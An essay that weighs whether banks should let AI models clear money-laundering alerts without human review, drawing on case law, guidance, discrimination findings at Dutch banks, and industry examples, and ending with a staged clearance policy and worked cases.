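A British bank must report suspected money laundering, and the courts treat suspicion as something a person thinks. In the leading case, Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars and claimed wages for people who weren't working there. The money went into her bank accounts, and a jury convicted her of helping him keep it while knowing or suspecting that he was involved in crime. The trial judge had told the jurors that any "inkling or fleeting thought" counted as suspicion.

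In 2006, the Court of Appeal set a stricter test in *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva*. The defendant must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be firmly grounded or even reasonable. The court still upheld the convictions because it considered the judge's mistake technical.

The argument for having a person look at every alert is that if suspicion is a thought, software can't have one. On this view, a model can calculate that an alert has a 0.01% chance of mattering, but only someone who has looked at the alert can decide whether they suspect the customer.

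The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), a body of financial trade associations that writes British industry guidance, seems to agree. In *Monitoring customer activity* (2021), a consultation draft, it wrote that staff intuition, direct contact with customers and the practical experience to spot a transaction that makes no sense "cannot be automated". Womble Bond Dickinson reports that JMLSG later confirmed the changes it had proposed to that chapter. Regulation Tomorrow's *JMLSG publishes revisions* (2026) lists revisions to other chapters only, so the wording is probably still current.

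But that passage is mainly about noticing unusual behavior. A cashier who sees a stranger doing all the talking for the restaurant owner has the kind of contact JMLSG describes. A first reviewer works from a file and may never speak to the customer, so they have much less such contact. The guidance is therefore a good reason to let staff report their worries, but a weaker reason to have someone read every alert that software raises.

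The argument also leaves out a second legal test. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, employees of a regulated firm can commit an offence if the information they had gave them reasonable grounds for suspicion and they didn't report it, even if they suspected nothing. And clearing an alert requires only that nobody suspects the customer, which is the case when nobody reads the alert.

That last point should also worry supporters of automatic clearing, because a bank could use it as an excuse for making sure nobody looks. English civil law covers something similar under "blind-eye knowledge", which means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier ruling that such a suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". A bank that knows one in 2,000 of its cleared alerts matters has no such suspicion about any particular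 customer, but its position is much weaker if it knows that 40% of a certain group of alerts would lead to SARs and still leaves them unread.

A small probability can't amount to suspicion by itself. If a one-in-2,000 chance were "more than fanciful", the hypothetical bank would have to report all 6,000 of its lowest-scoring alerts every month to include the three that matter. The court didn't give a figure, but a threshold that low would make reports useless to the police.

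The argument does support a narrower rule, that a model's low score should not close a report someone has made, such as a cashier's worry about the restaurant owner. The court discussed someone who suspects a crime but, on further thought, honestly dismisses the idea, and said a jury might need careful directions in such a case. Dismissing a suspicion is a mental act too, and a model can't do it for someone else.

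### A decision on the customer's own facts

Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford defends human involvement on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalizing from others. A model can't provide this, because its probabilities describe groups of similar past alerts. A person can consider a fact that no earlier case included, such as a flood that closed the local branch for three weeks and left a business owner with a pile of cash to deposit.

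In practice, human reviewers generalize too. A guide for community banks from The NewsLink Group (2025) warns that analysts may clear alerts faster for familiar types of customer. Nobody writes that habit down, so it is harder to find than a model's bias, which the bank can test for on thousands of old alerts. Reviewers also differ, so two customers with identical facts may get different decisions.

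A defender of individual justice could reply that even a biased reviewer might notice the flood, which a model with no data on floods cannot take into account. This matters most when the bank is about to question, restrict or reject a customer. A customer whose alert the system clears has little reason to complain about being judged as part of a group, because the judgement went in their favor. In FinTech Global's round-up, Tim Khamzin of the software company Vivox AI similarly would let machines sort screening alerts but not make the final decision to freeze an account or end a relationship.

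Software can also consider individual facts more than the argument implies. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report on how governments assess who is likely to break the law, contrasts two uses of anomaly detection. Card companies compare a payment with the cardholder's own habits, so an anomaly may well mean someone has stolen the card. Welfare agencies compare claimants with a norm for the whole population, such as a typical household, so an anomaly may show only that someone lives differently from most people.

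The same contrast applies to clearing alerts. A system might rely on the restaurant's own record, closing the alert because the restaurant made similar deposits last July, or it might rely on the records of other restaurants, closing the alert because those in wealthy districts rarely launder money.

### Weighing crime against the burden on customers

A bank that tries to catch more crime usually bothers more innocent people. Suppose the hypothetical bank could clear another 1,000 alerts a month without review. It would spare 100 innocent customers questions about their money but miss five more cases. If it keeps reviewing those alerts, it questions 20 innocent people for each extra case it catches. The bank can measure that ratio from data, but whether it is acceptable is an ethical judgement.

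The NewsLink Group's guide makes the board and senior managers responsible for deciding how much risk to accept. It also treats the design of customer risk scores as partly an ethical question, including whether large amounts of cash should count for more than political connections. It concludes that a person must make the final decision on every alert.

A policy needs human values, but it is fairer for the bank to choose openly how many innocent people it will question to catch one criminal, and apply that ratio to everyone, than to let each reviewer decide. If one reviewer would question five and another would question 50, customers' treatment depends on who is working that day.

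Scott Nice of the software company Label takes this view in FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of compliance decisions in automated systems?*. Nice calls the phrase "system decision" misleading, because a system that suppresses an alert is carrying out decisions people have already made about rules, thresholds and acceptable risk. Janet Bastiman of Napier AI insists in the same article that a human must decide whether to discount, escalate or report. Yet Bastiman seems to accept that software may discount alerts under a rule that people have checked in advance and linked to a risk assessment. If so, the two mostly disagree about what to call the decision.

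A policy can still produce results that its authors would have rejected if they had thought of the case. A reviewer may be the first to notice, so the bank needs a way for reviewers to challenge the policy as well as apply it. Reviewers don't have to read every alert to find such cases, because a random sample will also include them if they are common enough.

If people judge the policy instead of each case, it matters who they are and what they consider. JMLSG warns firms not to set alert levels so that the system produces just enough work for the existing staff, and not to set them so low that staff get too many false positives. The customers who have to answer the bank's questions don't sit on its board. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, makes a similar complaint about AMLA's consultation on monitoring customers, which asked about the firms that do the monitoring but not about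 the customers. A board that never hears from people whose payments the bank has held up will probably underestimate how much its policy harms them.

### Who takes the blame

Areg Nzsdejan of Cardamon points out in FinTech Global's round-up that machines can't be prosecuted, fined or disqualified. Nzsdejan would let AI make a wide range of compliance decisions, but where a named person is accountable for a decision, Nzsdejan wants that person to sign off on it. The argument depends on assuming that someone must answer for each of these decisions and that only a person can.

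In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a problem he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. When a machine learns its behavior from experience, its makers and operators may not be able to do either, so there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Suppose a model clears an alert on a money mule because of a pattern that neither the vendor nor the bank knew it had learned. The vendor didn't choose the pattern, the compliance officer couldn't see it, and no reviewer opened the file.

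Requiring a signature on each clearance would make someone answerable, but perhaps the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it, rather than the human whom a car's crumple zone is built to protect. A reviewer who has 30 seconds to approve each of a model's recommendations is in this position.

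Many compliance software vendors would place responsibility earlier in the process. In FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of decisions in the age of automated compliance?*, Mike Lubansky of Red Oak argues that accountability no longer rests only with "who clicked approve", but also with the people who configure, supervise and validate the system. Lubansky thinks targeted sampling with good records is often easier to defend than human review of everything with poor records. Vendors benefit if banks automate more, but their view also puts the blame on people who had real choices.

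It helps with Matthias's problem too. Nobody can predict which alerts a model will get wrong, but a bank that has tested the model can predict roughly how many. Suppose an officer approves a class on evidence that at most one cleared alert in 1,600 is a missed case. At 6,000 clearances a month, the officer has accepted up to about four misses. If there are 30, the officer has to explain why the evidence was wrong or why nobody stopped the system. If the bank can't predict even the number of misses, someone can still answer for the decision to use the system without knowing it.

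Authorities already hold individuals responsible in this way. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. He had received warnings about the bank's cap on the number of alerts its monitoring system produced. The fine was for his oversight of the system, not for a mistake on any particular alert. In Britain, a firm's nominated officer can go to prison for up to five years for failing to pass on an employee's report that gives grounds for suspicion. An alert that software closes never reaches that officer, so somebody else at the firm must answer for those closures.

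Lubansky divides responsibility among the executive in charge of compliance, the group that approved the automation and the team that monitors it, but each could blame the other two. One named person should therefore approve the whole class of cases that the model may clear. That person also needs the power to withdraw the approval. Otherwise, the bank has only shifted the blame to someone more senior who also lacks control. It would be unfair, for example, to blame Bank of America's compliance staff for the accounts that colleagues kept open against their advice.

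Nzsdejan suggests that AI companies may one day accept limited liability, backed by insurance, for some kinds of decisions. The insurance could compensate a bank for a fine, and perhaps a fraud victim for a loss. But nobody can insure a person against losing the right to work in finance, which may be the penalty senior managers fear most.

### Two calls for a ban

Some human rights groups want governments to ban such automated systems. In June, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule, and its ban would apply even when a person makes the final decision. Three months later, Privacy First called for a ban that would also cover banks and other private firms, since they carry out a public task when they look for crime.

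Drawing on its own investigations and a survey of 133 academic publications, Amnesty International argues that no reliable record exists of who has committed fraud or crime, so models learn from substitutes such as arrests or mistakes on benefit forms. Those records overrepresent the people authorities have watched most closely. The model then directs more attention to the same people, the authorities find more offences among them, and the new records seem to confirm the model. Human review comes too late to prevent this because the unequal treatment begins when the system selects someone for scrutiny.

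Much of this applies to banks, whose labels also record only whom reviewers found suspicious. Reviewers are not good at correcting a model's mistakes. It is also unclear how much crime the checks prevent. Privacy First cites a March report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose title describes the benefits of the banks' anti-money-laundering work as unknown. If so, a bank that weighs crime prevented against customers burdened is guessing how much crime it prevents.

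However, Privacy First goes further than its main source, a report by Amnesty International, when it infers that firms cannot use automated risk profiling against money laundering. Amnesty International describes fraud detection in the financial sector as outside the report's focus and recommends safeguards for such uses, including independent impact assessments and a halt to any system whose operator can't show that it respects human rights.

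Amnesty International's definition may also leave out much transaction monitoring, because it exempts checks based on concrete facts about an individual, such as a mismatch between the income a worker and an employer declare. A rule that flags four cash deposits of $9,500 responds to something the customer did, but a score that rises because of a customer's age, district or country of birth is much closer to what Amnesty opposes.

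As an alternative, Amnesty International suggests random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of a check. A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism proposed the same for public authorities in May. For money laundering, random selection would miss almost every case. If the hypothetical bank has a million customers and each of its 200 monthly cases involves a different one, a random check of 4,000 customers would include, on average, fewer than one of those 200. The 4,000 alerts the bank leaves to reviewers include 197. Amnesty International would reply that a higher detection rate can't justify discrimination. That is a serious objection to using ethnicity or a close substitute for it, but a weak one to using the $9,500 deposits.

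Privacy First's proposal is hard to reconcile with its ban. It wants firms to monitor low-risk customers far less and concentrate on high-risk groups, but deciding which groups are high-risk is profiling, even when done by hand. Like automatic clearing, the first half of the proposal would have people look less often at customers who are probably harmless. But Privacy First also wants banks to collect less data about these customers, whereas a clearing system still monitors everyone.

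The foundation's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Banks can't tell customers about suspicions, and vendors and authorities reveal little, so outsiders can't check whether a system is fair. If automated systems ever become good enough, Privacy First would want a right to challenge them and an independent body with access to confidential information. A bank that wanted to clear alerts automatically could accept the second demand without much difficulty by showing an outside examiner its test results for each group of customers.

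### Discrimination at Dutch banks

The evidence behind these demands comes largely from the Netherlands. In a 2024 KPMG survey of 2,498 people for the finance ministry, 264, about one in ten, had experienced discrimination by banks or payment firms, according to the EU human rights agency (FRA)'s *Database 2012-2024 on Anti-Muslim Hatred*. NL Times' *Dutch banks not doing enough to prevent discrimination in anti-money laundering checks* adds that people with non-Western backgrounds reported discrimination most often and that the main complaint was excessive checks.

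The Dutch human rights institute ruled in 2024 that the bank ING had discriminated against two customers. NL Times' *ING discriminates on foreign-sounding names* reports that ING had blocked several payments by one of them, a woman, since 2021 because the description included her husband's name, which did not sound Dutch. Each time, the bank asked for his full name, address and date of birth. The other customer had trouble paying his brother, who has an Arabic name. ING denied that the names were the only reason.

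In May 2025, ING apologized to customers for how it had questioned them. NL Times' *ING apologizes to customers for discriminating anti-money laundering approach* gives the example of Muslims whom banks asked to explain the money they send to family abroad every Ramadan. ING called the discrimination unintentional and promised to stop asking about things it already knew.

Banks have a partial defense. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, a representative for the banks says that the European Commission and FATF decide which countries are high-risk, and that the checks take no account of ethnicity or religion. Rabin Baldewsingh, the government's coordinator against discrimination, says a practice can discriminate unintentionally, though he partly blames the law. Both can be right, because a rule that mentions only a country will mainly affect people with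 relatives there.

The Dutch central bank questioned 25 banks and found that their measures against discrimination varied widely in effectiveness, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. *Combating Discrimination by Banks* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, links customers' experiences of discrimination largely to investigations of customers and transactions.

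The surveys measure what customers experienced, so they can't show how often equally risky customers were treated differently. They also don't separate the role of the software that raised an alert from that of the employee who wrote the questions. But in the woman's case, the bank repeatedly asked for the same details, which an employee could have prevented by remembering her husband's date of birth. Keeping people in the process did not protect these customers, but a system that recognized when the bank already had an answer might have.

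The big Dutch banks expect to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work (Dutch News, 2026). The Court of Audit wants checks to focus more on high-risk cases. If banks choose those cases badly, the customers who already complain most will face an even larger share of the checks.

### Who is left under review

Clearing alerts that look normal can widen the gap between groups even as it reduces scrutiny for everyone. Suppose 8,000 of the hypothetical bank's 10,000 monthly alerts concern majority customers and 2,000 concern a minority, and 2% of the alerts in each group deserve escalation. The model clears 6,000 alerts.

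| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Cleared automatically | 5,400 | 600 |
| Left for reviewers | 2,600 | 1,400 |
| Chance of human review | 32.5% | 70% |

Before the change, a person reviewed every alert in both groups. Afterwards, fewer minority customers face a review, but an alert on one of them is more than twice as likely to be reviewed as an alert on a majority customer. The minority's share of the reviewers' work rises from 20% to 35%, although its alerts are no riskier. Reviewers who see these customers so often may also come to think of them as suspicious.

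Some sensible precautions make this worse. A novelty check sends unfamiliar cases to people, and more alerts on minority customers will look unfamiliar because the model has seen fewer of those customers. Proving that a group is safe to clear also takes thousands of clean reviews, so the majority would get automatic clearing first simply because it is larger. A group with 5,000 alerts a month could reach 4,800 clean reviews in a month, while a group with 200 would need two years.

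The bank can reduce the gap by basing its clearable class on facts that any customer can show, such as a documented salary or a payment to the same relative as last year. It can also rerun the model on a sample of cleared alerts with only the customers' names changed to Arabic or Polish ones. If some of the alerts no longer clear, the model is responding to the names. This test won't catch indirect effects, such as the effect of the payment's destination, so the bank must also compare clearance rates between customer groups among alerts that turned out to be harmless.

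Quality samples help prevent the feedback loop that Amnesty International describes. In these samples, reviewers also look for crime among customers the model rated as normal. If the bank includes those results when it trains its next model, that model learns from more than the customers the previous one flagged. Quality sampling is random selection on a small scale, and it costs far less than choosing every check at random.

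### Money for a mother abroad

Suppose Amina has sent her mother €300 a month for six years, and €900 in Ramadan. Her mother lives in a country on the EU's high-risk list, so each payment raises an alert. If the bank excludes all such payments from automatic clearing, a person will review Amina's payments 12 times a year. The rule is simple and easy to audit, but nearly all the people it affects will have family in those countries.

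None of the four arguments requires 12 reviews. Nobody suspects Amina of anything, and her own history explains the payments better than any comparison with other customers. The board should decide once whether to burden everyone who has relatives in her mother's country, because that is a question of values. The person who approves the class of cases the model may clear can answer for the result.

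It would be better for a person to review Amina's file thoroughly once a year and confirm who receives the money and what amounts to expect. The system could then clear the other 11 alerts if they match what the reviewer confirmed, and send the file back to a person if the recipient changes or the amount jumps. The sanctions check would still run on every payment. Unlike Bank of America's suppression rule, this clearance would have clear limits and an end date. EU law requires enhanced checks where high-risk countries are involved, so a bank should ask its supervisor whether one full review a year is enough.

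Someone who finances terrorism could build up the same history by sending small sums to a supposed mother. But a reviewer learns no more from the twelfth identical alert than from the first. The bank is more likely to discover the lie if it spends that effort checking the relationship once. Asking Amina every Ramadan why she is sending more money adds almost nothing, and it is what ING apologized for.

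### Cash before leaving home

Claire is preparing to leave an abusive partner. For two weeks she withdraws €250 in cash every evening from an account she normally uses only for bills. She also changes her phone number and asks the bank to stop sending letters. Comparing Amina's activity with her own history helped her, but the same check makes Claire look highly suspicious. A thief who had taken over her account might do the same things, and so might Claire if her partner were forcing her to hand over the cash.

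A good model would not clear this alert, because nothing in the file explains it. The danger to Claire comes from what the bank does next. If it freezes the account, she may be unable to leave. If it calls the old number or writes to the house, her partner may find out. If a thief has taken over the account, a call to the new number will reach the thief instead of Claire.

Choosing between these risks takes ethical judgement, and a policy can't fully settle the choice in advance. A trained person might invite Claire to a branch through the app, see her alone and check her identity there. A reviewer with four minutes and no training in domestic abuse might freeze the account, so human review doesn't guarantee a good decision. But it lets someone think of an explanation that isn't in the data and ask who could get hurt if the bank acts on the wrong explanation.

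Claire's case supports requiring human judgement before a bank contacts or restricts a customer, more than before it closes an alert. If a system had wrongly given her alert a low score and closed it, she would have left with her money and never known about the alert. But if a thief had made the withdrawals, closing the alert would have cost her the money.

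## How institutions draw the line, and a worked policy

In 2026, some institutions let software close alerts on its own, while others with similar alerts require a person to confirm every closure.

### Where firms drew the line in 2026

The software company FIS requires an analyst to confirm every closure. Its agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, gathers the evidence on an alert, links each statement to its source and recommends a decision. The Paypers reports that FIS wants the agent to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash deposits from structuring, as the reviewer had to do in the restaurant owner's case. In May, Amalgamated Bank (2026), which helped design the agent, called the work a pilot and stressed the role of human judgment.

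Amalgamated now projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review by more than 90% and for a deeper investigation by about 98%, based on a comparison of its current process with what the agent should be able to do. Cuts that large could weaken the safeguard, because a five-minute review shortened by 90% would leave an analyst 30 seconds to confirm a closure, which is too little time to check the records.

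Genpact, which runs financial crime work for banks, similarly requires an analyst's approval before its tool takes any regulated action, according to The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*. Genpact projects that handling time will fall by up to 80%. Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, says that "all judgments remain with our team" in the McKinsey report that The Tribune covered.

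The Dutch Banking Association also says that people decide whether to send a SAR. But Dutch banks' triage models close some alerts before a person sees them, so a model can still prevent a SAR from being sent.

Flagright, a compliance software company, offers full autonomy for low-risk alerts. Flagright's technology chief, Madhu Nadig, explains in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that a bank uploads its written procedures and the software sets up an agent to follow them. The bank can then compare the agent's decisions on old alerts with its analysts' decisions, though this won't reveal cases the analysts missed. Nadig also says such agents can clear a backlog of low-risk alerts in minutes. If a backlog held 100,000 alerts and 0.25% deserved escalation, the agents could wrongly close 250 alerts before anyone checked a sample.

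In some products, a setting determines whether the model can clear a case without human review. According to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025), Sigma360's agent for screening alerts can either recommend a decision or close the alert, as the client prefers. A bank that buys such a product should control who can change that setting as strictly as it controls the model.

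Starling Bank, which the FCA fined for its screening failures, now has an agent that investigates a monitoring alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers (2026) reports that Starling has not disclosed how far people review these decisions or how many alerts the agent handles. An outsider can't judge the system's safety from its speed, and would need to know what share of alerts it closes without human review, how many of those closures people check afterwards, and how many are wrong.

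HSBC appears to do the opposite. In Regulation Asia's *Shedding Light on HSBC's Use of Machine Learning for Transaction Monitoring*, the bank says machine learning has reduced false alerts so much that it can send every alert to a skilled investigator to handle from beginning to end. This may well be an improvement, but a bank can review every alert and still miss cases that never raise one. If the hypothetical bank stopped raising its 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts, people could review every alert it did raise, but they would miss the three cases among those 6,000 each month.

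### What banks have measured

The most useful measured result comes from *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023) by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks. At one of them, identified only as "Bank B", a model closes 7% of monitoring alerts, and staff check a sample of the closed alerts. The bank reopens a closed alert if certain conditions occur within 90 days. The model and a tool that shows all the information about an alert in one place together save each investigator one to three hours a day.

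Bank B says it seldom has to reopen an alert, which gives it confidence in the model. But HKMA doesn't give the reopening rate, and a low one could also mean that the conditions or sample checks fail to catch cases the model missed. A launderer who does nothing new for 90 days may never meet the conditions. The scale is also modest, since 7% of the hypothetical bank's alerts would be 700 a month, not 6,000.

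A global bank reported much larger gains from better detection. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes how the bank replaced fixed rules with a model that scores customers' behavior. False positives fell by 60%, and the bank detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. The same reduction at the hypothetical bank would remove 5,880 of its 9,800 harmless alerts, which would save almost as much work as automatically clearing 6,000. The global bank supplied its own results, and HKMA doesn't explain how the bank counted suspicious activity. Still, a bank with poor rules may gain more by replacing them than by closing the alerts they produce.

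None of these accounts includes a rate of missed cases, so the hypothetical bank can't assume another bank's line is safe to copy. It needs a policy that lets it collect its own evidence on missed cases.

### A class that people can test

The bank should start with something much narrower than its 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts. Suppose one of its rules flags every transfer from abroad above $5,000, so that customers with foreign employers raise an alert every payday. The policy defines the clearable class in one sentence:

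**The system may clear an alert if its only cause is a salary payment from an employer named on a contract or payslip that a reviewer accepted in the past 12 months, the amount is within 20% of the average of the last six payments, every required field in the customer's file is complete and someone confirmed it in the past 12 months, and the model gives the alert a probability of 0.01% or less.**

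Two people who apply this definition to the same 100 alerts should choose the same ones. They would probably disagree if it said "routine income from a trusted source". Requiring six earlier payments also excludes new customers.

Suppose 2,600 alerts a month fit the definition and the exclusions below remove 600. The other 2,000 belong to the safer group, where 0.01% of alerts deserve escalation.

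### Exclusions that override the score

An alert goes to a person, however low its score, if any of these applies:

- The customer, the employer or a bank involved in the payment may match a sanctions list, and nobody has settled the match.
- A required field is blank, contains a placeholder or failed to load.
- The payment uses a product that the bank has launched or changed since it last tested the class.
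- In the past two years, a news report or official source has linked the customer or employer to crime.
- The bank has filed a SAR on the customer, an employee has reported a concern, or the police have asked about them.
- The decision would restrict the customer, change their risk rating or mute a monitoring rule.

Bank B in Hong Kong treats some of these facts differently. Its model's score includes earlier suspicious transaction reports, recently opened accounts and political exposure. Enough reassuring facts might therefore outweigh an earlier report, which they could not do if the report were an exclusion.

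An exclusion helps only if the reviewer then deals with the problem. DNB, the Dutch central bank, found that ABN AMRO often closed investigations despite higher risks, even when essential information was missing or customers had not fully answered its questions. Under this policy, a reviewer who gets an alert because a field is blank must therefore fill it in or escalate the alert.

Reviewing the 600 excluded alerts costs $15,000 a month. Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile if at least one in 1,600 deserves escalation, and some exclusions may not meet that standard. After a year, the bank can count how many alerts under each exclusion deserved escalation and consider narrowing the exclusions that fall short. The exclusions for sanctions and for restrictions on customers should stay regardless of the count, since they also protect the bank's legal position and its customers.

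### Four stages

The class gains freedom in stages, and the bank sets the conditions for each before it begins.

| Stage | What the system does | Length | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records what it would clear, while reviewers decide without seeing this | 5 months | At most one wrong clearance in 10,000, and reviewers catch at least 80% of seeded cases |
| Recommendation only | Shows reviewers its recommendation and reasons | 1 month | No excluded alerts recommended for closure, and accurate reasons in 500 files |
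| Capped closure | Closes a random half of the class, at most 50 alerts a working day | 3 months | No excluded alerts closed, and at most one wrong clearance in 1,500 sampled |
| Full class | Closes the whole class | Until the approval expires | A new silent run before any wider use |

Three months of silent running would be long enough for 6,000 clean reviews, but a safe class could easily fail that test. If the test instead allowed one miss in 10,000 reviews, a class with a true miss rate of 0.01% would have an 81% chance of passing, up from 62%. A class exactly at the 0.0625% limit would still have only a 4% chance.

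The Dutch Banking Association says that banks don't always need to run an old and a new system in parallel, and that it is unrealistic to expect a new system to find every SAR the old one found. This policy still includes a silent run, which adds little work because reviewers handle the alerts anyway. It allows one miss because the second point is fair. The association also warns that banks often shorten their reviews of sampled cases, for example by not contacting the customer. Shortened reviews should not count towards the 10,000.

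The recommendation stage is a poor test for missed cases because reviewers may follow the system. It is better for checking the records and the reviewers. The bank can mix in 200 old cases that deserved escalation, falsely recommend closing 100 of them, and leave the other 100 without a recommendation. If reviewers catch 80 of the cases without a recommendation but only 60 of those with one, the bank knows that analyst confirmation would be a weak fallback if the system failed.

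The cap limits the damage from faults that appear only in live use. Suppose an error lets ordinary alerts into the class, and 2% of them deserve escalation. In the first week, the system can close at most 250 alerts, including five that should have been escalated. People check half of the closed alerts, so they should catch about two of the five and stop the system.

### What returns the class to people

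Any of the following stops automatic clearing and sends the class back to ordinary human review, with the model's scores hidden:

- The system clears an excluded alert.
- Reviewers find two wrong clearances in the quality samples within 12 months.
- Reviewers catch fewer than 70 of 100 seeded cases.
- The weekly number of clearances changes by more than a quarter, and nobody can explain it within two working days.
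- The bank changes the model, its data or the rule that raises the alerts.

Clearing one excluded alert is enough to trigger a stop, because only faulty software would break those rules. A single wrong clearance in a sample may be bad luck, so stopping a class takes two in a year. If the true rate of wrong clearances stays at 0.01%, samples of 500 a month have only an 8% chance of stopping a safe class in a year. If the rate jumps to 0.25%, the second wrong clearance should appear after about two months.

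The Dutch association treats a sudden shift in the data as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem. That makes sense for a model that raises alerts. But if a model closes alerts, the bank should pause the model before investigating, since a pause costs less than $2,000 a day in lost savings.

A planned change to the model doesn't have to interrupt clearing. Bank C, another of the Hong Kong banks in HKMA's case studies, runs its current model and an updated one on the same data and compares the results before it switches. The hypothetical bank could do the same, using the new model's results only for comparison while the old model continues to clear alerts.

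### Expiry, records and a named owner

Every clearance relies on a reviewer having accepted the employer's documents. That acceptance expires after 12 months, or sooner if the employer changes its name, owner or bank account. This avoids the problem at Bank of America, where software kept reusing analysts' old clearances. The approval of the whole class of cases also expires after 12 months.

HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) gives a precedent for the yearly review. It describes an institution that compiles an annual summary of how many customers, alerts and productive cases it has, and what share of alerts lead to a report to the authorities. A committee approves any changes and records its reasons. The hypothetical bank should add the results of its quality samples, because the other figures could look excellent while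 the system was closing alerts that mattered.

The system records the data, the model's version, the reason for closing and the result of each exclusion check. Any reviewer or investigator can reopen the alert without asking permission. The system also reopens it if, within 12 months, the customer triggers a different kind of alert, the employer disappears from the company register, or the bank files a SAR on anyone the employer pays.

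The HKMA leaves responsibility for AI systems with boards and senior management, but a board can't watch weekly figures. The policy therefore names the head of transaction monitoring as the owner of the class. The owner signs the approval, receives the sample results directly and can stop the system the same day. To restart it, the owner needs the agreement of the team that tests the bank's models, because a department that saves money by clearing alerts shouldn't decide alone whether clearing them is safe.

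### Reviews saved and cases missed

Once the system clears the full class, people still review 500 of the 2,000 alerts as a quality sample. The table compares this with reviewing all of them.

| Each month | People review all 2,000 | System clears 2,000, people sample 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cost of reviews | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Cases that deserve escalation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
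| Cases missed after any sampling | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The bank saves $37,500 a month and misses an extra 0.12 cases, or about one every eight months. At $50,000 each, those extra misses cost $6,000 a month. If the true rate were at the 0.0625% limit, the bank would miss an extra 0.75 cases a month, which would cost the full $37,500 it saved.

In the first year, the bank avoids only 6,000 reviews, worth $150,000, because it clears no alerts without human review for six months and then works under the cap for three. After that, it avoids 18,000 reviews a year, which cuts its workload by 15%, from 10,000 alerts a month to 8,500.

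The original proposal to clear 6,000 alerts would have saved 5,500 reviews a month after sampling, so the bank gives up almost three-quarters of that saving under this policy. Some of the other 4,000 alerts are probably just as safe to clear. The bank can define further classes for them and test several silently at once, but each class must qualify for approval separately.

### An engineer's salary

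Marta designs bridges for a Canadian company that pays her $6,200 a month. In January, a reviewer accepted her contract and a payslip. In June, she gets a raise and the company sends $6,600, which triggers the usual alert.

The system checks the exclusions first and finds that none applies. The payment is the alert's only cause, the amount is within 20% of her average, and her file is complete. The model gives the alert a probability of 0.004%. The system closes it and records that the payment matches a documented salary after a rise of about 6%.

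If the company pays her a $12,000 bonus in December, a person will review the alert because the amount is outside the range. A person will also review her next salary alert after the reviewer's acceptance expires the following January.

### A very low score and a news report

Joseph keeps the accounts of a foreign shipping company, which has paid him $7,000 a month for four years. His latest alert gets a probability of 0.001%, about one-sixtieth of the cost rule's limit. But 11 days earlier, a newspaper reported that prosecutors had charged the company's owner with evading sanctions.

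The model uses only payments and customer records, so the news can't affect its score. The exclusion for recent adverse information sends the alert to a reviewer, who checks whether sanctions cover the company and whether Joseph's payments have changed. Joseph may well only keep the books, and the reviewer may well close the alert. Even then, the review costs only $25, and the low score didn't justify skipping it because the model's data lacked the most important fact.

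If the company employs other customers of the bank, a reviewer can investigate it once and share the findings. A person must still close each employee's alert until the exclusion ends.

### Fourteen salaries from a company that does no business

A foreign consultancy pays $5,400 a month to each of 14 customers. The consultancy has no real clients, and the 14 do no work for it. Each keeps $400 and passes on the rest. The company is on a public register and the contracts look genuine, so reviewers accepted all of them. Every alert fits the clearable class, so the system closes all 14 each month.

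That is 70 times the expected 0.2 missed cases a month. An average of 2.4 missed cases a year can therefore mean several years with none, and then a whole false payroll missed at once.

The quality sample includes about a quarter of these alerts. If reviewers recognized 80% of those they saw, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one in the first month. But they may recognize fewer, because the same kind of contracts fooled their colleagues. If they recognize only 20%, the chance is 51% in the first month and 88% within three months. These figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent. If none of the reviewers can recognize the scheme, they won't find it by sampling.

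The policy therefore needs another check. Each month, the system lists every employer whose payments led to five or more clearances, and an investigator looks at each employer's payments together. Here, the investigator finds 14 nearly identical contracts, one shared phone number and no sign that the company has ever had a client.

The investigator reopens every alert the company's payments caused, and the bank considers filing SARs on the customers involved. The owner stops automatic clearing for the whole class, even if the samples have not yet found two misses. Before the bank tests the class again, it adds a condition that an investigator must verify any employer that pays five or more customers.

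Permanently sending all salary alerts back to reviewers would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who opens one customer's file sees a registered employer, a plausible contract and a regular salary, but not the other 13 contracts.
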